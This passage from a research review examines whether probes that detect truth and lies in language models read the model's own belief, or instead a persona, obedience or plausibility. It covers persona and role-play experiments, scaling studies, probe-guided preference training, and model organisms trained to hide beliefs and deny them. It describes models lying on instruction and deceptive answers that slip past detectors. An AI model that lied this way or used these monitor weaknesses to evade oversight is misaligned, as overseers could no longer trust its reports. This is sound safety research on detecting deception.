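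A harder version of the experiment trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on difficult questions with Bob. Developers expect to face the same step, from questions people can label to questions they can't. The share recovered fell to 75%, which would be an AUROC of 0.80 in the invented example. Most of what the probes learned therefore carried over, but the loss was not trivial.

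"Hard" here only means harder than the training questions. The researchers still had the correct answers, which they needed to score the probes. The test may also have been easier than the vault example. Bob would have answered the training questions wrongly, so the labels ruled out a probe that reads his view, whereas a human simulator agrees with every label that people can supply. Alice was always right, so the labels could not rule out a probe that reads what she would say, but in this experiment such a probe would have scored just as well as one that reads the truth.

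Systematic errors may also make the truth unusually easy for a probe to find. If Bob's answer to a sum always differs from the correct one in the same way, the model may have to compute the correct answer first. It doesn't have to work out the truth in this way when speaking for someone who believes a myth.

### A scholar living in 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, used a prompt instead of special training to make models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, up from 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe scores also moved towards "true".

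Either the persona changed what the models treated as true and the probes detected the change, or the models still treated the claims as false and the probes tracked the role. The scores and the answers are correlated in both cases, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ghosh therefore removed the truth directions from the models' activations. If θ is a direction of length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

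x′ = x − (x · θ)θ

Suppose the activation x is (2, 1) and θ is (0.6, 0.8). The score of x along θ is 2, and removing the component along θ leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0. The removal doesn't change the part of x at right angles to θ. If a model relied on θ to decide whether to call a claim true, removing it should undo much of the persona's effect.

It undid only 0% to 13% of the effect on the answers. If a model had gone from calling 5% of the claims true to calling 60% true, a 13% reduction would leave it at about 53%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. This probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

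Some other feature produced by the persona must therefore drive most of the change in the answers. This favours the second explanation but doesn't establish it, because a changed belief could also affect the answers through directions that the probe missed. Roger's experiments with CCS suggest that models spread truth-related information over many directions. Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

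This result is compatible with the experiments in which Marks and Tegmark changed a model's answers by adding a truth direction, if the model has several ways to reach the same answer. Adding the direction can then influence an answer that doesn't depend on it, and removing the direction tests only for that dependence.

A lie detector can work without reading the cause of a false answer, but only if the truth score stays low when the answer is false. In Ghosh's experiment, the score rose along with the false answers, which is a problem for detection whatever the mechanism.

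### Whether the model stands by the claim

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether beliefs had changed by challenging them, using 15 historical personas, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote two sets of false statements on the same topics. The historical figure would have believed one set, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and rejected the other.

The researchers inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would use it in its reasoning. They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

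| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Extended character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Extended character training trains the model using a written description of the character's worldview and then the character's reflections on itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow, harmful data, here bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. The last row uses different false claims, and its rise in probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them.

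Ordinary role-play seems to leave the model's belief mostly unchanged. The fine-tuned model took on the character's identity in 98% of test answers, but it usually gave up the claim when challenged, often without dropping the character. The probe results were consistent with this behaviour, since the model more often defended statements with higher truth scores, although the relationship was weak.

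The probes' scores shifted in these tests, though much less than Ghosh's title suggests. Under prompting, false claims that the person would have believed scored higher relative to false claims that the person would have rejected than they did in the model without a persona. This happened for all 15 personas. To check whether the truth probe was simply detecting what the character would say, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate the two sets of false claims. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

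The choice of layer could explain some of the difference between the two studies. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in Llama's chat format, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

Their figures also show that a probe can respond to plausibility rather than truth. After fine-tuning, falsehoods the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on average, but training had added only 0.05 of that. They must already have scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the model took on any role, perhaps because they sound reasonable or because many texts assert them.

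An emergently misaligned model defended false claims more often than true ones, and its truth direction rotated, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. If the model now believes the false claims, it is not lying, and even a perfect belief probe would not flag them.

### The character's belief or obedience

A probe that seems to track a character's beliefs may be tracking something simpler, as Farquhar and colleagues found with Alice's opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues designed tests to distinguish some of these possibilities. They had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians, party members from Orwell's *1984* and other characters who deny well-known facts.

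In the first version of the test, every false answer came after a persona prompt and every true one after an ordinary prompt. Most of the earlier probes the researchers tried looked reliable, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The table gives the AUROC in both versions for four of the probes, along with two further tests.

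| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Character's private belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the private belief test, the model played a character such as Nora, who believes 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. A probe that read Nora's belief would score 13 as the true answer. In the obedience test, the model had to give a sum in a certain format, such as square brackets. The test compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. An AUROC near zero means the probe nearly always gave the wrong answer in the right format the higher truth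 score.

The "did you lie?" probe almost never tracked Nora's belief instead of the truth, but it nearly always tracked whether the model was following instructions instead. Staying in character is a way of following instructions, which could explain why this probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order under the same persona prompt. Ghosh's scholar may involve the same confusion, since the prompt asks the model to call an old falsehood true.

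The new probe's training data included questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, with labels based on the facts, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising. Its result under the same persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data included no such characters. On Llama and two Gemma models, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 in both versions of the persona test.

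Obedience can't be the whole explanation, though. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests of private belief, obedience and likely wording, but it scored 0.171 under the same persona prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many such confusions remain undiscovered.

The other person can also be the user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, 2026) found that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy, where a model says something to please the user. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had moved the representation of sycophancy further from those of other kinds of truth. A probe trained on all kinds together could still find a general direction.

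### Roles that build up over a conversation

A persona prompt assigns a role in a sentence or two, but a model can also drift into one during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary yes-or-no questions and tracked their scores as a conversation progressed, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they subtracted the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's score, then added up the differences. A negative total means that the probe scored the incorrect answers higher overall.

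The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the total turned negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data, labelled by what was factually true.

The improved probe still failed in longer role-plays. In one, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe's total for questions about chakras was negative, while its total for basic science had hardly changed. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. The chakra result is clearer evidence of error, because people disagree about the right answers to questions about consciousness.

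Several details suggest that the scores followed the role the model was playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped with the side the model was taking. The scores barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. When the model reviewed and criticised its statements about chakras, the scores moved partway back. A lasting change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with each turn, and Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation.

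The researchers read the activations after the answer was in place, so they could not test directly whether the model used these representations to answer. In a separate experiment, they shifted activations before the answer, along a direction that made the model say yes more often in an empty conversation. After the chakra role-play, the same shift made the model say no more often. The effect of adding or removing a direction may therefore depend on when in a conversation it is done.

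Training probes without labels, using CCS, did not help. Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on ordinary questions with no prior conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on the ordinary questions.

Von Klinski and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues both trained probes on examples where the model was supposed to answer wrongly, and both used Gemma 3 27B. It is unclear why this remedy worked for the former's persona prompts but failed over the latter's conversations. The length of the role-play may be responsible, but the groups also asked different questions and read different tokens. Lampinen and colleagues read the "Yes" or "No", while von Klinski and colleagues read the marker that ends the answer. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on Lampinen and colleagues' conversations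 would help to separate these explanations, since von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and list longer conversations as future work.

### Larger models in the same role

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the role-plays on two smaller Gemma 3 models. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal in a weaker form, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. Of all these results, this one most directly supports the prediction that probes will follow characters more as models grow.

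The researchers point out that the smallest model may have been too weak to make sense of the conversation, so it is hard to attribute the difference to size alone. This problem matters less for whether probes remain reliable as models grow more capable, because following a long conversation is part of being capable. But the comparison covers only three models from one family and two conversations.

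Sturgeon and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with Qwen 3 8B. Fine-tuning on answers in character raised the probe scores by about the same amount on both models, 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. Emergent misalignment raised them by 0.28 on Llama and 0.15 on Qwen. Training that goes deeper than role-play may therefore have changed the larger model more, but the two models come from different families, so something other than size could explain the difference.

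In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, probes often failed more severely on the Gemma models, which have 27 and 31 billion parameters, than on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Failures therefore did not consistently worsen with model size, but one of the Gemma models is much newer than Llama and may be more capable despite being smaller.

None of these studies ran the same persona test, with a probe trained to ignore obedience, on a whole family of models from small to frontier. The characters were also easy cases, because they were all wrong about things that people already know. The harder case is a fictional expert who disagrees with the model about a question that no person can answer. The quirky models come closest to this case because their questions varied in difficulty, but the researchers still knew every answer.

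## Measurements across model sizes

The studies of characters compared at most three sizes of one model, but simpler tests cover many more models. In these tests, researchers use the same method to train a probe on each model, then compare the probes' accuracy with the models' size or capability. Accuracy usually rises with size or capability. But larger models also encode more facts and follow instructions better, and either could raise a probe's accuracy without making it a better measure of what the model represents as true.

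Marks and Tegmark made an early comparison of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that truth directions emerge with scale, because the larger models seemed to represent truth in a more abstract way that applied across more topics and sentence structures. Three models from one family are too few to show how fast accuracy improves, or whether it keeps improving.

### A power law for truth probes

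Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the rate of improvement on 20 base models, which are trained only to predict text. They took facts from the large database Wikidata5M and wrote a true and a false version of each, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". Each false ending is true of someone else, so it isn't unusual for such a sentence. The probes were also tested on different relations from those they were trained on, so a probe trained on birthplaces might be tested on military service.

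They trained two kinds of probe on each model. One was logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. The other read every layer at every token, smoothed the token scores, and took the highest. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

With a million labelled statements, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 on the largest, with 72 billion. The seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to the curve

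error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86, a reduction of about 14%. The other four families follow curves of the same form with different slopes.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Reduction in error per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 60% |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 54% |
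| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 40% |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 32% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 21% |

The fit means little for OLMo 3, which has only two data points, because a line can pass through any two points. A tenfold increase in size removes more than half of the error in one family but only about a fifth in another, so a developer could not assume that a slope fitted to someone else's models applies to their own.

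Larger models also needed fewer labels. Wu and Wei describe the error after training on D labels as

error = E + (0.5 − E) × B / (B + D√N)

where E is the error with unlimited labels, from the first formula, and B is a constant for each family, 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.18 for one with 72 billion. With a million labels, the errors are 0.10 and 0.06. Most of the larger model's advantage at 1,000 labels therefore comes from how quickly its probe learns. This matters for lie detection, where labelled examples are scarce.

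Wu and Wei found that the error of the simple last-token probe also fell with model size in every family. They saw no sign that probes have to become more complex to stay accurate, contrary to a prediction made by those who expect extraction to get harder. For Qwen2.5-32B, their formulas predicted errors of 0.077 for the simple probe and 0.065 for the all-layer probe. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has almost thirty times as many weights as the simple one.

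Lie detectors have to work on chat models rather than base models, and training a model for chat could change how it represents truth. On the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the simple probe's error was lower than on the base versions at all seven sizes. On two newer chat models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the error was about 0.005 higher than predicted from the curve for the Qwen3.5 base models. Chat training therefore did not greatly increase the probe's error on this test.

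The error also fell during pretraining, while the number of parameters stayed fixed. Size is therefore only part of the explanation, and what models learn from further training also reduces the error.

### How much of the improvement is knowledge

Further training mostly teaches a model more facts, and this alone could explain the curve. Wu and Wei chose many obscure subjects so that famous names would not fill the sample. A small model may never have learned where Bruce Darnell served, and then a probe has no belief to detect.

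Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, and a perfect belief probe gives high scores to the statements it knows to be true, low scores to those it knows to be false, and random scores in between to the rest. The probe can rank a true statement below a false one only if the model knows neither, and it does so half the time. Its error is then

error = (1 − k)² / 2

A probe that detected belief perfectly at every size would produce the measured errors of 0.18 and 0.056 if the smallest model had learned 40% of the facts and the largest had learned two thirds. The whole improvement could also come from a probe that got better at detecting belief while the models' knowledge stayed the same. The truth test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

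A second dataset partly controls for knowledge. Wu and Wei turned some of the same facts into conversations in which a user states a claim and the assistant agrees, as in "Yes, that's right". The probe has to detect when the claim is false. They kept only facts for which the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one, expecting larger models to know these facts too. The probe's error still fell with size in all five model families, which suggests that knowledge does not fully explain the drop.

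However, the filter is weak. About one pair in eight passed it, and a model that answered "yes" to a random 85% of statements would pass about as many (0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 13%). The small model presumably answered many of the passing pairs from knowledge, but a good part of them could be lucky guesses, and larger models would still have an advantage on those. The researchers also scripted the assistant's agreement, so the test measures whether a probe can recognise a false claim in a conversation, not whether it can detect flattery that a model produces on its own.

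Some answers could also be guessed from spelling. One of the relations in the truth test is a person's given name, and a reader who knows nothing about Kawakami can tell from its spelling that "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" is true. A classifier that read single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this relation. Larger models may also be better at detecting such resemblances.

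### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues avoided most of the knowledge problem by using only questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Before their study, most evidence on lie detection came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. Another group had found that the instruction probe did poorly on a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one model was not enough to tell whether capability was the cause.

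They tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using the prompted lies about trivia from Varied Deception. Three were the instruction probe, the "did you lie?" probe and the classifier based on unrelated questions. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged whether the model was lying. It was given the conversation, including any written reasoning, but not the prompt that had asked for a lie. They tuned the detectors on separate questions and prompts and tested them on about 5,000 answers.

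All four detectors did better on more capable models. The Spearman correlation between balanced accuracy and the Artificial Analysis index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The averages in the table, calculated from the results for individual models, show the size of the effect more clearly.

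| Capability index | Models | Instruction probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 20 to 39 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 40 and above | 11 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

(The classifier based on unrelated questions could not run on three of the models in the middle row, because it requires turning off their reasoning.)

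Scores rose modestly for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The judge, which does read it, improved most, partly because newer and more capable models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model is told to lie, that reasoning often includes the plan to lie, so this part of the gain is unrelated to how models represent truth. The judge's worst scores, between 0.53 and 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 and the two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first.

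The trend is less clear among the most capable models. The instruction probe averaged 0.88 on the five highest-ranked models and 0.89 on the next six, so it had stopped improving. The "did you lie?" probe averaged 0.83 on the top five and 0.90 on the next six. A rise followed by a fall would fit the view attributed to Olah, but Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, both from the same developer, account for most of the drop. The other three models in the top five averaged 0.88.

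Cooney and colleagues put particular effort into GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested. They varied the type and amount of training data, the type of classifier and its settings, but no detector that read a single layer exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.91. A detector with that accuracy would catch 83% of lies if it flagged 1% of honest answers. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable model they tested, the best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning reached 0.84. They consider this level of accuracy insufficient for confident claims about what a model believes.

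### Differences that come with capability

Eleven of the 31 models come from the Qwen family, and models from one developer share training data and methods, so the 31 results are not independent evidence. The models also differ in much more than capability. Most of the lowest-ranked ones are older, and a probe might work better on newer models because developers now train them to reason at length, even if capability itself has no effect.

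Qwen3.5-4B has about as many parameters as the older Qwen3-4B, but it scores 27 on the capability index compared with 14, and the instruction probe's accuracy was 0.89 on the newer model and 0.64 on the older. Size alone made less difference to accuracy. Among the four Qwen3 models that use all of their parameters for every token, accuracy rose from 0.64 at 4 billion parameters to 0.87 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.74 at 32 billion. The 14-billion and 32-billion models have the same capability score.

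The Gemma 4 models came from one developer at one time, which removes much of the variation unrelated to size. Even so, the direction of the trend across sizes depended on the detector.

| Detector | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

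The three rows do not all rise with model size, as they should if larger models simply represented lying more clearly. The instruction probe identified most of these lies from the activations of Gemma 4 31B, so the activations evidently contain enough information to do so, but the follow-up recipe failed to extract it. Von Klinski and colleagues found that, on the same model, a "did you lie?" probe ranked most answers given under a persona prompt in the wrong order. A developer who had tested only the follow-up recipe on the smaller Gemma models would have had no warning that it would fail on the 31B model.

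Deception may also be easier to detect in more capable models because they follow prompts better. If a prompt tells a model to play a con artist and keep up the lie when questioned, a stronger model may follow the instruction more fully and represent the role in more detail. The instruction probe, which is trained on such prompts, would then work better on stronger models even if it had learned nothing about belief. It failed when the model had to deny knowing the user's gender, which fits this explanation, since a probe that measured belief should have worked there too.

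Some role-play prompts in Varied Deception might also change what a model believes, so Cooney and colleagues recommend the dataset mainly for comparing detectors. If these prompts confuse weaker models more easily, some of the improvement with capability would come from more accurate labels.

### Results that do not rise with size

Some other studies found no steady improvement. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, used a difference in means to detect deception that models chose on their own. The AUROC was 0.84 on Gemma 3 4B, 0.97 on the 12B model, and 0.92 on both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The smallest model had the lowest score, but scores did not rise with size among the three larger models.

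The sharpest decline appears in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On ordinary test data, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then changed the style of the text. According to a summary of the paper, the average AUROC across eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot, was 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model, where 0.5 is chance.

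Kumar retrained the probes on data that included four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average rose to 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. The activations had therefore contained the information already, and Kumar calls the decline with size an artifact because it came from narrow training data.

That is a fair description of what the models represent, but it fits the recipe less well. The original recipe would have failed if a developer had moved it from the 4B model to the 27B model, and the failure would not have shown up in scores on ordinary data. A larger model may represent more features that happen to match the labels in a narrow dataset, which would give its probe more ways to learn the wrong one. Pessimists describe this same mechanism, although here the competing features concerned style rather than anyone's beliefs. Varied data fixed the problem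 because Kumar knew that the style had changed.

The near-perfect scores on ordinary data also need caution, because the labels came from the instruction in the prompt. Models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie, and the summary reports that the model may not have deceived in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. A probe that detected false answers should have ranked many of those cases with the honest ones, so an AUROC of nearly 1 suggests that the probe was detecting the instruction.

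The same experiments roughly show how widely models spread this signal. Kumar limited the probes to the few directions along which the activations varied most. With one direction, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80. With five, it was 0.91 on the 1B model, 0.98 on the 4B, 0.94 on the 12B and 0.99 on the 27B. Probes on the larger models did not require more directions, which again counts against the prediction that probes will have to become more complex.

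*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that larger models are better at pretending not to know something. On smaller models, its classifiers recognised concealment more reliably than people did, but they did not transfer reliably to other architectures or new topics. Because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations, a classifier applied across architectures may depend on the models' words instead. If so, the result would mean that larger models lie more convincingly, which would make probes more valuable but would not show that they will work.

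Comparisons that give every model the same small training set could also understate how well probes can work on the largest models. Wu and Wei's formula implies that a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model gains almost nothing after 39,000 labels. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training data from 39,000 examples to about 153,000 on three very large open-weight models in *Telling FIBS*, the probes' AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons, clearly in nine. Their data covered 28 kinds of deception instead of one kind of factual statement, and a probe probably needs more examples when there is more variety to learn.

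### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector that misses some lies can still be useful if the system around it uses its warnings well, for example in preference training. There, a labeller judges which of two answers is better, and the model learns to give answers like the preferred ones. If the labeller believes a plausible lie, the training rewards lying. Having an expert check every answer would prevent this but would cost too much.

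Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a method that uses a probe to decide who labels each answer. They trained a linear probe on activations from the model's middle layer, using answers labelled truthful or deceptive, and used it to score the answers in the preference data. A reliable but expensive labeller judged the answers the probe flagged as suspicious, and a cheap labeller, who could be fooled, judged the rest. They used these judgements to train a reward model, which scored the language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

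The effect of model size was hard to predict. Larger models should make lies easier for a probe to detect, but a larger reward model can also learn more about which lies the cheap labeller misses, and a larger language model can exploit those errors better. The researchers ran the method on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They measured undetected deception, the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive and that the probe missed.

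When the probe's threshold was set to flag 99% of the deceptive answers in the preference data, undetected deception fell from 34% on the 1B Llama model to 14% on the 405B model. It also fell with size across the Qwen models, but less consistently at thresholds that flagged fewer deceptive answers.

This result measures the whole system more than the probe. The probe flagged 99% of the lies in the preference data at every model size, so the larger models' improvement can't be explained by the probe catching more of those lies. The improvement must have come from what the models learned from the probe's judgements, or from how well the probe worked on the new answers they produced. Training a model on a detector's judgements can make the detector less effective. Even the largest model still gave undetected deceptive answers one time in seven.

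In a cheaper version of the method, the researchers dropped the labeller and penalised every flagged answer. This worked about as well, but only because the probe rarely flagged honest answers. When they trained the probe on different data, it flagged honest answers more often. The table gives the share of honest answers flagged by probes that caught 90% of the deceptive ones.

| Probe's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
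|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the preference training | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK benchmark | 3.7% | 67% |
| True and false statements | 14% | 43% |

The probes trained on other datasets missed no more deception than the original one. But on the Qwen model, the number of honest answers that an expert would have to check rose from 190 to at least 4,300 out of 10,000, which removes most of the savings. Which dataset transferred better also depended on the model. False alarms were also common when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on text written by other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. When set to catch a high share of deceptive answers, the probe flagged more than half of the honest ones.

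The favourable trend with size comes from the top row, but a developer would often have no labelled lies from the task at hand, as in the lower rows. The dataset, DolusChat, is also easier than the cases that cause most concern, because the conversation always contains the information that reveals the lie. The researchers acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would do better than a probe on this dataset.

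### Questions that nobody can check

Each of these studies needed known correct answers. Wu and Wei looked up their facts in a database, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions, and DolusChat supplies the relevant facts in the conversation. Each study used the same questions for its smaller and larger models. A test of ordinary facts therefore becomes easier for models as they grow more capable, while the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues become more common outside the test.

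With these questions, both sides of the theoretical argument also predict the same rising curve. A probe that detects the model's own belief will do better as the model learns more facts, and so will one that detects what a well-informed person would conclude. On a fact about Bruce Darnell's military service, for example, the two probes give the same answer whenever the database is right.

The results are evidence against the concern that representations of truth become harder to read in larger models, even for everyday facts. Studies have not found this so far when probes are trained on sufficiently varied data. The results provide much less evidence on whether a probe could keep working on everyday facts but fail where people are wrong or cannot tell what is true.

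Some experiments come a little closer to those cases by training on easy questions and testing on harder ones. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on comparing numbers, and it classified computer commands much better on Llama 70B than on Llama 8B. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers two models, and people could still tell which commands were malicious.

Extending the curves to larger models does not solve this problem. Wu and Wei's formulas predicted the error on the next larger model in a family to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, which makes them useful for planning. The first formula would predict an error of about 0.03 for a Qwen2.5 model with a trillion parameters. That prediction could be accurate for facts from Wikidata even if the probe were tracking what Wikidata's editors would say rather than what is true.

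## Tests on models trained to hold a hidden belief

To tell whether a probe tracks a model's belief or what an informed person would conclude, researchers need a model that believes something an outside observer would not guess. They can create one by training a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known trait, such as a hidden goal that it denies having. Someone who reads only the denial has no reason to doubt it, so a probe that tracks what people would conclude should score the denial as true. A probe that tracks the model's belief should score it as false.

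The test only works if the model really holds the belief, and that is hard to establish.

### False answers without a hidden belief

Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behavior without necessarily changing its beliefs. Suppose researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may still know the right answer and give another one. It may have learned to associate the name with certain answers without registering that they are wrong. Or it may have come to believe that the right answer is different when Alice asks. The answers look the same in all three cases, but the model is lying only in the first. In the other two, a detector that flags nothing is working correctly.

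They compare the reflex to a dog's whining at the door because whining has led to playtime in the garden, not because the dog wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. Watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical could show which explanation is right. Researchers can likewise test a model by changing the situation in ways that should matter only if the model has the supposed belief.

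Wrong labels put a ceiling on the score of even a perfect detector. If a share f of the answers labelled as lies are not lies, a detector that reads belief perfectly catches 1 − f of the supposed lies and flags no honest answers, so

balanced accuracy = ((1 − f) + 1) / 2 = 1 − f/2

If 40% of the supposed lies are mislabelled, a perfect detector scores 0.80. It would score 0.50, which is chance, only if none of them were real lies. Mislabelling alone can therefore easily explain a mediocre score, but it can explain a score at chance only if almost all the supposed lies are mislabelled.

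Researchers can also try to plant the belief directly by training a model on many invented documents written as if a false claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this worked better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly, and that how realistic they looked mattered much less. But the method sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, and Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check a planted belief in the same ways as any other.

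### Why checking the belief is a form of lie detection

Checking whether the model holds the hidden belief is awkward because the researchers have also trained it to deny that belief. Any method that reveals the belief anyway has, in effect, detected the lie. Cooney and colleagues describe this as circular because researchers can only build tests from lies they already know how to detect in at least one setting.

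Testing a probe only on lies revealed by a model's written reasoning could make the probe look better than it is. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. Researchers can confirm only those 60, so they test a probe on them, and it catches 80%. If it would have caught only 10% of the other 40, its true catch rate is 52%, but nobody can measure that 10%. The bias disappears if lies revealed in the reasoning are no easier for a probe to catch than the rest. Cooney and colleagues consider it an open question how strongly a lie's visibility in the reasoning is related to how easily a probe catches it.

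Researchers can reduce this circularity by choosing a belief that affects more of the model's behavior than the denial. A model that believes its user is a woman can deny knowing the user's gender and still use feminine word forms when it translates her sentences into French. The translations are then evidence for the belief, while the denial itself does not reveal it. Smith and colleagues find this approach promising, but it limits which beliefs researchers can study, and the model may still be playing a role.

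A belief that appears when a model translates text may be inactive when the model denies it. Cooney and colleagues count a false denial as a lie only if the model holds the belief while denying it. They say that some earlier work, including the benchmark Liars' Bench, required only that the model hold the belief in some context.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four open-weight models and divided into seven datasets. Two of the datasets come from specially trained models, called model organisms. One conceals that it knows the user's gender, and the other answers questions falsely when a trigger phrase appears. In the other five datasets, ordinary models lie because of an instruction, a game, a compromising stock trade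 or a harmful request.

Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained new probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four of the datasets. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the model, and for a probe trained on half of the given dataset and tested on the other half.

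| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, to win a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender (model organism) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that activations differ between the lies and the honest answers in every dataset. The difference may not be one of belief, because a probe trained on the same dataset can use anything that separates the two groups, including the topic of the question. The other probes did not improve with a more flexible classifier. One that could also use products of pairs of numbers in the activation averaged 0.42 across the four datasets and two depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

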